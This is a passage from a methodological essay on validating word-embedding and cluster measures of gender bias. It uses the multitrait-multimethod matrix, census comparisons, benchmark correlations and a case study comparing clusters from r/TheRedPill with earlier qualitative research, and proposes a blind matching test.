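In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and three co-authors surveyed research on bias in language technology and, according to van der Wal and colleagues, found that researchers often defined bias poorly and in ways that didn't fit their stated goals. Blodgett's team wanted researchers to tie each measure to a specific harm. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach similarly argued that work on fairness in automated decisions should keep the construct separate from its proxies. The problem extends well beyond bias. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 tests of language models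 by Bean and colleagues. More than half of the tests had a contested definition or none, and slightly less than half had no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

Van der Wal and colleagues point out that research on intelligence has progressed without a definition that everyone accepts. They don't ask for one for bias either, but they do ask each team to state its assumptions, including where the bias is supposed to be. A cluster from r/TheRedPill could be evidence about the forum's comments, its members' beliefs, or the embedding itself. Coders can check claims about the comments by reading them, but checking claims about beliefs would require a survey of the members, since people also post things they don't believe.

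Defining bias first also helps researchers see what a method leaves out. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that gender bias may include both stereotypes, such as the idea that women are passive, and the habit of treating men as the default. Clustering words that lie close to "she" or "he" is better suited to finding stereotypes. Writers who treat men as the default often don't mention a man's gender, so the habit may leave no distinctive words near "he". Clusters could therefore match coders' judgments about stereotypes perfectly and still be a poor measure of gender bias as a whole.

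### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check several predictions at once. Researchers measure at least two constructs, which Campbell and Fiske called traits, and use at least two methods for each. They then put the correlations between all the measures in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, to separate agreement due to a shared construct from agreement due to a shared method.

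Suppose researchers study 50 forums and two stereotypes: that women matter for their looks, and that women belong in caring roles. For each forum, a program measures how strongly the clusters about looks and about caring lean towards women. Coders separately count the share of posts that express each stereotype. The correlations in this table are invented:

| | Looks, clusters | Caring, clusters | Looks, coders | Caring, coders |
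|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, clusters | – | | | |
| Caring, clusters | 0.75 | – | | |
| Looks, coders | 0.55 | 0.52 | – | |
| Caring, coders | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 | – |

The clusters seem to separate forums with a lot of sexism from forums with little, without showing which stereotype is involved. The clusters about looks have a correlation of 0.55 with the coders' count of posts about looks, but the clusters about caring predict that count almost as well (0.52). Researchers who checked only looks would miss this and could reasonably report convergent validity.

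The two cluster measures also correlate at 0.75, whereas the coders' two counts correlate at only 0.30. If the coders are right that the two stereotypes are only loosely related, much of the 0.75 must come from the method (psychologists call this a method effect). For example, forums with more text might have more stable vectors and therefore stronger clusters of every kind.

If the clusters distinguished the two stereotypes, the correlations between clusters and coders would be clearly higher for matching stereotypes (0.55 and 0.50) than for mismatched ones (0.52 and 0.48). The clusters' 0.75 would also be much closer to the coders' 0.30. How low the mismatched correlations and the 0.75 should be depends on how closely the researchers expect the stereotypes to be related, so they need to define the stereotypes here too.

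The matrix also requires a lot of data. With 50 forums, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.72, which is too wide to distinguish it from 0.40. The King's College team used a few text collections, and Pan and colleagues used stories from three language models. Neither had nearly enough data to fill in such a matrix.

### Bias tests that group by design

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide a larger, real example, although it doesn't involve clusters. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they adapted the matrix to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare language models. The team, which includes Jacobs and Wallach, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. They checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order.

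In the bias benchmarks, rankings depended more on the benchmark's design than on the group it covered. The rankings for gender and race within one benchmark were more alike than the rankings for gender from two different benchmarks. If the scores reflected "gender bias" and "racial bias" as constructs, the two gender rankings should have been more alike. In a second comparison, which covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

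Desai and colleagues also looked at BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

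They don't treat every weak correlation as a fault. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which combines five signs that need not correlate with one another. Bias could be a similar composite. If so, a cluster measure and a coder's count might disagree because each captures a different part of it. Researchers can judge whether that is acceptable only if they have said which parts they mean to measure.

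### Job statistics: bias or accuracy?

Researchers can avoid comparing one uncertain measure with another by using facts from outside the text. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used American census figures on who works in each occupation. They averaged the vectors of men's words to get a centre m and those of women's words to get a centre f, and scored each occupation w by the difference between its distances to the two:

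bias(w) = |w − m| − |w − f|

A positive score means that the occupation is closer to the women's words. In the Google News embedding, the proportion of women in each occupation (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 46% of the variation in scores. Occupations with about as many women as men scored close to zero. The relationship was also stable over time. In embeddings trained separately on texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990, a score of −0.05 consistently corresponded to a workforce with about 12% women.

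Whether this match with job statistics validates a measure of bias depends on what the measure is meant to capture. An embedding that places "nurse" near "she" to the extent that nurses are women accurately reflects the labour market. But van der Wal and colleagues describe job statistics as an imperfect substitute for a measure of stereotypes. People can think of a job as men's work even if most people who do it are women, and a job with only a small majority of one gender can be strongly stereotyped. A perfect match would even count against a measure of stereotypes, because the measure would then add no information to the statistics.

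Garg and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They used Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Across the occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding scores, and the census figures for 41%. When they put both into one regression, the ratings remained significant (p < 0.00001) and the census figures did not (p > 0.2). When the embedding placed an occupation closer to women than the gender makeup of its workforce would predict, raters also tended to consider it more feminine than that makeup would predict (correlation 0.65).

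This is better evidence that the measure captures stereotypes than the match with the census, because the two explanations led to different predictions, but it doesn't rule out the influence of the workforce. People learn stereotypes about jobs partly by seeing who does them, so the two predictors overlap, and a regression tends to give more weight to the one with less error. The census figures were from 2015 and the news articles from a longer period, which would have made the census a less accurate predictor.

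Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, extended the comparison to combinations of groups, such as Black women or rich men. They took 143 occupations and calculated whether each was closer to words for men or women, White or Black people, and rich or poor people. They then crossed two of these scales to sort the occupations into four quadrants, and compared the results with 2022 labour statistics.

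The embedding's totals roughly matched the statistics. White men had 59% of the occupations in the embedding and 48% in the statistics, and Black women had 9% and 5%. The differences between the two distributions were not significant, although for race and gender the p-value was 0.06. But totals can match even when individual occupations are in the wrong quadrants. The embedding put an occupation in the right quadrant 57% of the time for gender and race, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class. Charlesworth and colleagues report that these rates don't differ significantly from chance.

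That conclusion seems too pessimistic. Their test statistics fit a chance rate of about 50%, which suits a choice between two options, not four. As with Cohen's kappa, the correct rate depends on how common each category is. For gender and race, White men alone would produce 28% agreement by chance (0.59 × 0.48), and the published percentages put the total between 29% and 44%. The observed agreement of 57% is above this range and gives a kappa of about 0.2 to 0.4, which is still low.

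Accuracy rose to about 70% when Charlesworth and colleagues kept only occupations with a clear majority, such as those with less than 30% or more than 70% women. Among the occupations near the middle, the embedding classified "judge", "accountant" and "bartender" as jobs for White men, but women held between 55% and 59% of them. Charlesworth and colleagues attribute such errors to the ambiguous statistics. However, a job that women mostly do and that the language treats as male is one of the best candidates for a stereotype, so removing these cases improves the measure's accuracy but hides some of the bias it might have detected.

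Charlesworth and colleagues also apply the procedure to personality traits, for which there are no such statistics, and argue that the results for occupations make the results for traits more credible. This support is limited, because a measure can track who does which job without tracking whom people consider honest. Garg and colleagues have more direct evidence about traits. They compared embeddings from the 1970s and 1990s with people's ratings of 230 adjectives from 1977 and 1990, and found significant correlations in both periods.

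### Predicting what systems do

Another outside standard is the behaviour of systems that use the embeddings. If an embedding links women with family and men with careers, software based on it might treat women unfairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that researchers had widely assumed, without testing it, that bias in embeddings leads to bias in software. Researchers first used the association test to show that texts contain human-like biases, and others later used it to predict how software would behave.

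The researchers trained embeddings, altered them to make their biases weaker or stronger, and built two kinds of system on them. For the systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, they compared performance on sentences that fit a job stereotype and sentences that contradict one. For the systems that detect hate speech, they compared performance on posts about different groups. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, the association test's results had no reliable relationship with the systems' behaviour. The pronoun systems showed a moderate positive correlation when built on word2vec embeddings, but none when built on fastText embeddings, which also use parts of words.

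Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two sides of this comparison had measured different biases. One version of the association test, for example, concerned maths and the arts, whereas the pronoun sentences were about occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings, and added versions of the association test that used words from the data for testing each system. The table gives the range of correlations they found between the association test and differences in performance:

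| System and type of bias | Standard word lists | Words matched to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The pronoun results are strong evidence for defining the bias first, because the same formula was useless with one set of words and an excellent predictor with another. However, Katô and Miyao also changed the words they used to strengthen or weaken the biases, and in the matched condition they directly altered the links between jobs and gender that both measures depend on. The results are therefore good evidence that changing those links changes the system, but weaker evidence that the test would predict differences between embeddings that nobody had altered. Even when the association test gave a score of 0, the pronoun system still did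 noticeably better on stereotypical sentences.

Matching the words didn't help with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that a post can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the vectors of single words aren't enough to predict how a detector will behave. Clusters could have the same problem with stereotypes that depend on tone or implication. Researchers also name clusters only after finding them, so there is usually no task to match them to. We can't tell from a cluster about women's looks in a forum whether a recruitment program trained on the same text would reject women.

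Some later studies measure a language model's associations from its responses instead of its embeddings. Their results are mixed, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about earlier research. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly four models linked occupations with pronouns before and after a prompt turned the sentences into a multiple-choice task. The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 in every model. However, the researchers deliberately used the same sentences and the same score in both conditions, so the agreement could partly be a method effect, in Campbell and Fiske's terms. The correlation also doesn't show whether the size of the bias changed. In one model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% after prompting, even though the occupations stayed in much the same order.

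The link is often weaker when the two tasks are less alike. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in five models' written reasoning with bias in their final answers. The correlation was below 0.6 in most cases.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class background. When forced to guess a person's status, the models gave a probability of high status that was 6 to 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, with identical evidence but different surnames. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero, a range the study defined in advance as negligible. None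 of the other three showed a consistent advantage for elite surnames.

The correlation between the strength of a model's association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, 62 points, yet its decisions hardly changed. A strong stereotypical association can therefore have little effect on a model's decisions, at least when the model has clear evidence about each candidate.

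### Two measures that agreed and missed the change

Agreement between similar measures can mislead, as a study from outside bias research illustrates. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds about either government surveillance or the claim that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view. Participants rated their agreement with the statement under debate before and after.

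The researchers also estimated people's opinions from their messages. They used a language model, GPT-5.5, to rate how far each writer agreed with the statement. They also used two embedding models to turn the messages into vectors, and a program to place each vector on a line between the two opposing positions, much as the association test places a word between two groups.

The two embedding measures correlated with each other at 0.73 across 1,209 messages, and with GPT-5.5's ratings at 0.55 and 0.65. By these figures alone, both had good convergent validity. But Liu and colleagues wanted to measure persuasion, so they compared each person's first and third messages. The change in GPT-5.5's ratings correlated modestly but significantly with the change people reported. The embedding-based change did not correlate significantly with it, so the researchers used GPT-5.5's ratings as their main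 measure.

One possible reason is that changes are harder to measure than positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score has a reliability of 0.80 in each round, and that people's scores in the two rounds correlate at 0.60. If the scores are equally spread out in both rounds, the reliability of the change is

(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

Half of the variation in the change scores would then be random error. Two embedding measures can also agree because both respond to the same vocabulary. In the study, a program that detects toxic language had this problem. It rated messages about social media as much more toxic than messages about surveillance. When the researchers replaced words such as "stupid", which was part of the statement that participants had to discuss, the difference shrank by about 90%. Similarly, members of a dating forum may write about looks regardless of what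 they think of women.

People's own reports are also an imperfect criterion, especially since the scale had only six points. Still, both the embedding measures and GPT-5.5's ratings showed that participants as a group moved towards the chatbot's position, and did so more slowly on the political topic. A measure can evidently capture the average trend without showing which individuals changed. Researchers who validate bias clusters on a whole collection of texts therefore can't assume that the same clusters will rank individual forums, newspapers or writers correctly.

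### Exploration and measurement

Researchers who use clusters for exploration can reply that this is the wrong standard for their work. Psychologists who design an intelligence test need strong evidence that it works because they will use it to rank people. Someone who clusters the words in a forum may only want to know which posts to read first, and if a cluster turns out to be about a dating app, they have lost only an afternoon. Requiring a full definition in advance could even defeat the purpose of discovery, because the team would have to list the stereotypes it was looking for, as the association test already requires.

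Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues partly support this reply. Despite their negative results, they conclude that the association test is still a good descriptive measure for social science and for studying bias in human texts. They object to using it to judge models. Their endorsement of the test as a descriptive measure is an opinion rather than a result, since their experiments tested only the behaviour of software.

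The reply works for clusters that researchers use as leads, but not for claims that one forum is more biased than another or that a quarter of the clusters about women concern sexual relationships. Those claims are measurements, and readers will read them that way even if the study is labeled exploratory.

A definition also does not have to list the themes in advance. Before running the program, a team could decide to count an association as a stereotype only if it goes beyond the meaning of the words and the group's actual circumstances. This would exclude "niece" for women and "rupees" for people with Indian names, but the program could still find a stereotype that nobody on the team had thought of.

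The team could also keep the two activities separate by randomly splitting the forum's posts in half. It would cluster one half, choose the clusters that seem important, and write a codebook defining each stereotype. Coders who had not seen the clusters would then apply the codebook to posts from the other half, and the team would check whether the clusters' words picked out the posts the coders had marked. The team would need to validate only the clusters it wanted to make claims about, and could use the rest to choose posts to read.

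## Whether a match with earlier qualitative studies is independent evidence

The King's College team relied on earlier research instead of defining the bias on r/TheRedPill before looking for it. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues write that their findings "are in line with and confirm previous social science studies" of the forum. Such a match is good evidence only if the earlier studies used a different method and the researchers comparing the results would have noticed and reported a mismatch. The clusters agree with earlier research on how the forum's members describe women, but much less with its findings about men, which the team do not mention.

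### The studies behind the match

Only one of the three works that the team cite in support of the match is qualitative. *Alphas, Betas, and Incels* (Ging, 2019) examines the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist websites and forums that includes r/TheRedPill. According to Ging, these groups often invoke victimhood and "beta", or low-status, masculinity, which complicates the usual link between masculinity and power.

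The other two works used word embeddings themselves. In 2020, Farrell and three co-authors used them to trace the jargon of the manosphere on Reddit. The other work analyzed Return of Kings, a blog run by a pick-up coach, by combining word2vec with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. The blog belongs to the same movement as r/TheRedPill but is a different site.

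Ferrer-Aran and colleagues sum up their results by saying that women are objectified while men engage in "articulations of aggrieved manhood", a phrase that also appears in the abstract of Ging's article. There is little sign of this grievance in the clusters, where the words for men include "leader", "genius", "inspiration" and "killing". The closest is "cuck", an insult for a man considered weak or humiliated. The grievance in the summary seems to come from the literature rather than the program.

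In a review of the field, the linguist Alexandra Krendel found only two studies devoted to the forum, and neither of the King's College papers cites them. Krendel (2020), *The men and women, guys and girls of the 'manosphere'*, reports that Van Valkenburgh read the 26 texts that the forum expects newcomers to know, about 130,000 words. These texts present evolutionary psychology as proof that women trade sex for men's resources and cannot love unconditionally. Dignam and Rohlinger analysed 1,762 contributions and found that members dehumanised women and urged one another to improve themselves. Their essay, *Misogynistic Men Online*, also describes how the forum's leaders kept it out of politics until the summer of 2016, then turned it towards supporting Donald Trump.

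Krendel's own study used corpus-assisted discourse analysis, which combines word counts with close reading. She collected 214,269 words from three sections of the forum, drew a random tenth of the lines that contained "woman", "girl", "man", "guy" or their plurals, and coded these 427 lines by hand. For each line she recorded who acts, who is acted upon, and how the writer judges them. Members described women as selfish, deceitful and driven by biology, and men as unhappy, insecure victims of women and institutions. About half of the 59 judgements of men were negative. In all except four of these negative judgements, the writer was reporting what outsiders think or blaming women or institutions for how men behave.

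Krendel, McGlashan and Koller then studied a larger collection, 10.9 million words from the most popular threads of r/TheRedPill and four other manosphere forums, in *The representation of gendered social actors across five manosphere communities on Reddit* (2022). They looked for words that regularly occurred within five words of "women", "girls", "men" or "guys" in all five forums. They found 432 such pairings and read 25 random examples of each, 10,800 lines in total. Forum members treated women as sexual objects but also portrayed them as violent towards men and as privileged over men in society.

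### Finding by finding

The table sets the main findings of these studies against the clusters and labels in the two King's College papers.

| Finding | Reported by | What the clusters contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are sexual objects, judged by their looks | Krendel; Krendel and colleagues | Labels for sex and appearance lean towards women | Recovered |
| Members often use sexual insults for women | Krendel and colleagues | "Slut" is one of the most biased clusters | Recovered |
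| Men can succeed at work, with money and with women | Krendel and colleagues | "Leader", "genius" and labels for power lean towards men | Recovered |
| Men are ranked from strong to weak | Krendel | "Leader" and "cuck" both appear, but not as a ranking | Partly recovered |
| Biology explains which partners women choose and leave | Van Valkenburgh; Krendel | "Commitment" and "exclusive" appear, but no biological explanation | Partly recovered |
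| The forum came to support Donald Trump | Dignam and Rohlinger | "Trump" appears in a cluster with "obama" | Partly recovered |
| Women lie to men and exploit them | Krendel | Nothing | Missed |
| Women are emotional | Krendel; Krendel and colleagues | Nothing | Missed |
| Society favours women over men | Krendel and colleagues | Nothing | Missed |
| Men and women differ by nature | Krendel and colleagues | Nothing | Missed |
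| Men are unhappy, insecure victims | Ging (victimhood only); Krendel | Power and toughness lean towards men | Contradicted |
| Women are violent towards men | Krendel and colleagues | Violence leans towards men | Contradicted |

The clusters recovered three of the twelve findings in full and three in part, missed four and contradicted two. This tally depends on how finely the findings are divided. Counting sex, looks and clothing separately would add hits, while counting each of the men's complaints separately would add misses. Some of the missing themes may be in the full output, which the team put online.

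The hits are mostly topics, such as sex, looks and leadership, while the misses are mostly claims: that women lie, that society favours them, and that the sexes differ by nature. The most important miss is the belief that women oppress men, which is common on r/TheRedPill. Ferrer and colleagues cite this belief themselves when they review earlier methods, as an example of how a forum's biases can run against common beliefs. Their program then associated men with power, egoism and toughness, and the paper presents these labels as a result without comparing them with that belief.

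### Who does what to whom

The two contradictions are contradictions only if "violence leans towards men" means that members see men as the violent sex. The program cannot establish that. The version of word2vec that the team used learns from pairs of words that occur near each other, and ignores their order. From the sentence "women hit men" it takes six pairs:

women–hit, women–men, hit–women, hit–men, men–women, men–hit

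"Men hit women" produces the same six. If half the forum's members complained about violent wives and the other half boasted of hitting women, the program could not tell the two groups apart. "Killing" and "beat" could lie close to the men's words because members write about men who kill, men who are killed, or men who beat rivals to a promotion. The clusters are therefore compatible with the finding that women are violent towards men, and contradict it only if a reader assumes that men are doing the beating.

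Krendel and colleagues tried to recover the roles by recording whether a word usually came before or after the group it described. "Blame" and "hate" tended to come before "men", in complaints about women. The same verbs also came before "women", but mostly in members' denials, such as "it's not that we hate women". Position is only a rough guide to role. "Given" tends to follow "women", which would suggest that women do the giving, but the phrase is usually something like "women are given preferential treatment". The researchers had to read the lines to find this out. Of the 84 times that "hit" followed "girls", 26 were "hit on", which means flirting.

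Embeddings built from grammatical relations could solve part of the problem. Levy and Goldberg built embeddings this way, so that "subject of hit" and "object of hit" count as different contexts. A program using them could distinguish women who hit from women who are hit, but it would still treat an accusation and its denial as similar.

The bias score creates a separate problem because it subtracts a word's closeness to men from its closeness to women. A word equally close to both, such as "different", scores zero, however important it is. Krendel and colleagues found "different" near all four of the terms they studied, often in claims that men and women are different by nature. If its cosine were 0.40 with the women's words and 0.40 with the men's, its bias would be 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, and the program would discard it. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding the belief that the sexes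 are fundamentally unlike each other, which underlies much of what the forum's members write.

### Other forums, other years

Some of the mismatch may come from the texts rather than the method. Krendel took about 70,000 words from each of the forum's three sections. One section was about men's rights, and its main subject was complaints about the treatment of men. In the section on Red Pill theory, whose members are mostly pick-up artists, she found no descriptions of men as insecure. The clusters came from 150 million words that were not balanced across sections. If most of those words were about picking up women, the grievances could be common in one section but rare in the forum as a whole.

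The finding about violent women also depends partly on another forum, r/MensRights, which contributed 46% of the words in the five-forum collection and the clearest quotations about women's violence. Krendel and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each pairing, including "girls" with "hit", to occur at least five times in every forum. But five occurrences in the nearly three million words from r/TheRedPill are too few to show a prominent theme.

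The dates of the data also matter. A single embedding trained on comments from 2012 to 2018 averages the years before and after the forum turned to politics. It also mixes long-standing members with newcomers, who have to learn the ideology. In *The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online*, Perry and DeDeo (2021) used the Reddit archives to study this learning process. In *Mapping the neo-manosphere(s)*, Gerrand, Ging and colleagues (2025) argue that the manosphere has changed too quickly for research to keep up. If clusters from a forum in 2026 disagreed with a study from 2019, the clusters might well be right.

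These differences could explain several of the mismatches, but they weaken the matches as evidence to the same extent. A team that dismisses disagreement with a study because it covered another site cannot count agreement with that study as confirmation.

### Why agreement can come cheaply

A match with earlier studies supports a method only to the degree that a worse method would have failed to produce it. The link between women and looks, and between men and power, also appears outside r/TheRedPill. Krendel describes a 2008 study by Michael Pearce of the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of ordinary English. Pearce found that it presented men as powerful, physically strong and responsible for violence and crime, and women as emotional and attractive, and as sexual partners. The King's College team found a similar pattern in Google News, where the labels for women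 concerned appearance and relationships, and those for men concerned power, violence, religion and sport.

Krendel concludes that r/TheRedPill differs from general English on this point, because its members do not portray men as the more powerful sex. So on power and victimhood, the clusters resemble her account of general English more than her account of the forum. Forum members do portray men as more active. Men were doing something with a direct effect on the world in 32% of the processes she coded, and women in 22%.

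Bayes' rule shows how little such a match is worth:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the method works) / P(match if it doesn't)

Suppose a method that captured the forum's own biases would associate women with sex and looks 90% of the time, and a method that captured only the gender patterns of ordinary English would do so 80% of the time. Someone who started with even odds that the method captures the forum's biases would be 53% confident after seeing this association (0.9 / 1.7). Now suppose the first method would find men's victimhood 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Someone who started with even odds would be 86% confident after seeing that finding (0.6 / 0.7). These probabilities are invented, but they show why a distinctive finding is much stronger evidence than a familiar one. The association of women with sex and looks is still some evidence, because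 the program did not associate women with sex on r/dating_advice.

The labels are also broad, which makes a match easier. One of the leading labels for men in the conference paper is "Toughness; strong/weak". Clusters of words for strong men and for weak men would both get this label, so it could be taken as evidence that forum users celebrate male strength or that they complain about male weakness. "Power, organizing" could fit a study that found that men hold power, fight each other for it, or have lost it. About 14 labels per gender were common enough for the team to compare. If each independently had a 10% chance of seeming to fit a given earlier finding, the chance that at least one would fit is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%.

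Readers also can't tell a community's attitude from a broad label. In *Negotiating extremism*, Lapan, Ophir and colleagues (2025) ran a topic model on 330,008 posts and comments from r/PurplePillDebate, where supporters and critics of Red Pill ideas argue. They grouped the model's 37 topics into themes, including relationships and gender norms. A researcher who expected to find this theme in r/TheRedPill would also find a match in r/PurplePillDebate, although many of its writers reject Red Pill ideas.

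The researchers making the comparison also knew what they hoped to find. Tom van Nuenen, who worked on both cluster papers, had co-written *Digital Hermeneutics and Media Literacy* (van de Ven and van Nuenen, 2020), which offers readings of the same community. This knowledge could have influenced which of almost 200 clusters the team discussed and how they interpreted them, as when they connected "commitment" and "exclusive" with evolutionary theories about women's loyalty.

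Finally, the studies are less independent than they look. The computer analysis of Return of Kings was checked against a 2016 study by Schmitz and Kazyak of fifty articles from twelve men's rights sites. They had found two main themes, advice on how to be a man and the portrayal of men as victims. The topic model produced 14 topics, including "Pickup" and "Goals and Growth", but none for victimhood. The later researchers took the matches as proof that the models were reliable, and suggested that the missing theme might itself be revealing, since admitting that men are dominated would conflict with the site's projection of male power.

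Ferrer-Aran and colleagues then cited this analysis as one of the studies their clusters confirm. Both papers justify their methods with the same phrase, "reliability in replicating existing theory". Each comparison is honest, but counting the citations overstates how much independent evidence they provide.

### When agreement does count

The best reason to treat the match as evidence is that different methods rarely fail in the same way. Suppose a close reading and a clustering program each have a 20% chance of wrongly reporting a particular theme. If their errors are independent, both will report it wrongly only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Checking a finding with different methods is called triangulation in the social sciences.

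The match on the objectification of women is independent evidence. Krendel coded sentences by hand with a framework from linguistics, while the King's College team compared vectors, and neither cluster paper cites her work. Both found that members describe women largely in terms of sex and looks, and it is hard to think of an error that would have produced this result in both.

The defence is weaker where the methods are alike. Both the clusters and the analysis of Return of Kings relied on which words occur together, and neither produced a theme of male victimhood. Marwick and Caplan (2018) found that theme with a different method. In *Drinking male tears*, they followed the word "misandry" (hatred of men) from the manosphere into mainstream use, and showed that its users portray feminism as a man-hating movement that victimises men and boys. In her doctoral thesis, *Analysing the linguistic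 features of the manosphere as hate speech* (2021), Krendel explains that she added the close analysis to reveal beliefs that counting words "may miss".

Some of the disagreements may come from weaknesses in the close reading rather than errors by the program. Krendel's 2020 paper reports no second coder, and the 2022 paper gives no figure for how often its three readers agreed. Both start from theories of how language expresses power between men and women, so their readers were more likely to notice power than, say, humour. A team with other interests might have produced different findings, and the clusters might have matched those better or worse.

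Supporters of the clusters can also rightly argue that a well-studied community is a sensible place to start, because researchers can check the clusters against earlier findings. But researchers should then report where the two disagree as well as where they match. Used in this way, the r/TheRedPill case suggests that researchers can rely on clusters with some confidence for what a community talks about, but should not rely on them for who is to blame.

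In 2017 Eric Baumer and four co-authors made a cleaner comparison, outside the study of bias. They analysed the same survey answers, about why people do not use social media, with a topic model and with grounded theory, in which researchers build up categories from the data by repeated close reading. Because both analyses covered the same answers, a difference in forum or period could not explain a mismatch, whereas it can for r/TheRedPill. The two analyses led to some similar conclusions and some complementary ones. Partial agreement is therefore a realistic expectation even under good conditions, and a match on every point would be suspicious. But survey answers are short and respond directly to a question, and people explaining why they left Facebook have less reason to use irony or coded language than members of a hostile forum.

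Michael Yoder and colleagues' 2023 study of a large incel forum is closer to the subject. They used text and network analysis to find members' names for groups of people, many of them names invented on the forum, and examined what members associate with each group. The associations suggested a belief that looks, gender and race fix a person's worth. Krendel and colleagues found something similar by close reading in other parts of the manosphere, where members see men and women as different by nature. So word associations can point to essentialist beliefs, at least when researchers examine each group's associations directly instead of keeping only the differences between two groups.

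Yoder and colleagues also found that terms for women were the most common but that mentions of other minority groups were increasing. A reader who knew only that the forum was misogynist would not necessarily have predicted the increase, and anyone with the posts and the list of terms can check it by counting again. Results like this add more to a method's credibility than another confirmation of the forum's misogyny.

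### A blind matching test

A fairer test would have different people produce the clusters, read the posts, and compare the results. It would start with a community that nobody has studied, so that none of them could have read earlier findings about it. New platforms and influencers have created many such communities.

Both teams would receive the same posts. The qualitative team would write its findings as short statements that specify who does what to whom, such as "members say that women exploit men for money". The clustering team would write a one-sentence interpretation of every cluster it wanted to report and list the findings that would count against that interpretation. Each team would deposit its list with a third party before seeing the other's. For r/TheRedPill, the King's College team would have had to decide in advance whether clusters about powerful men confirm or contradict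 a belief that women oppress men.

Matchers from neither team would then decide which qualitative statements the clusters support. They would see the real statements mixed with decoys. Some decoys would come from a study of a similar forum, to show how often a generic finding seems to fit. Others would reverse the roles in a real statement, changing "women exploit men" to "men exploit women". If the matchers accepted both versions, the clusters would contain the topic but not the claim.

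The result would be a count of hits, misses and false matches. Suppose the matchers find support in the clusters for 12 of 20 real findings and 8 of 20 decoys. Reporting only the 12 would exaggerate the agreement, because the clusters also appear to support 40% of statements that have nothing to do with the forum or get it backwards. The match rate is only 20 percentage points higher for the real findings. With lists this short, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. The researchers would need longer lists or several communities to distinguish a real difference of this size from chance.

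The matchers should also check what share of the clusters correspond to anything the readers found, because a program that produced 200 clusters could match every qualitative finding and still be mostly wrong. Unmatched clusters would not automatically be errors, since the program may have detected something the readers overlooked. The qualitative team could go back to the posts and look for it, provided it had already handed in its own list.

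Judging how many matches a good method should produce requires a second qualitative team, working separately on the same posts. If that team's list supported 14 of the first team's 20 findings, 12 matches for the clusters would be close to the human result, but if it supported all 20, 12 would be poor.

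## What it means when clusters and people disagree

Even a well-run matching test will leave some clusters that no reader recognises and some findings that no cluster contains. The program or the people may have made a mistake, or both may be right but answering different questions. The program may also have found a real bias that nobody had thought to look for.

A disagreement alone doesn't favour any of these explanations, so researchers can easily pick the one that suits them. The team that built a program can call every unmatched cluster a discovery, and a sceptic can call it noise. Settling the matter requires a further test whose result depends on which explanation is correct.

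### When the program is wrong

A bias score should depend on which words appear near a word, not on how common the word is. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested this by randomly shuffling the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion words, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its context. After shuffling, no word can have a real association with women or men. The researchers trained embeddings on five shuffled versions and scored the vocabulary with the same eight words per gender that the King's College team used. Common words still scored as associated with men. The effect grew with frequency and was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Valentini and colleagues suspect that this happens because the gender words also differ in frequency. Wikipedia contains "he" 11.8 million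 times and "she" 3.5 million times.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly removed most sentences containing "he" from real text, until the word occurred only about 10,000 times. Because the removal was random, the mix of words around "he" did not change. Yet in embeddings from GloVe, a common alternative to word2vec, "war" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess". With word2vec, the removal affected mainly the scores of common words.

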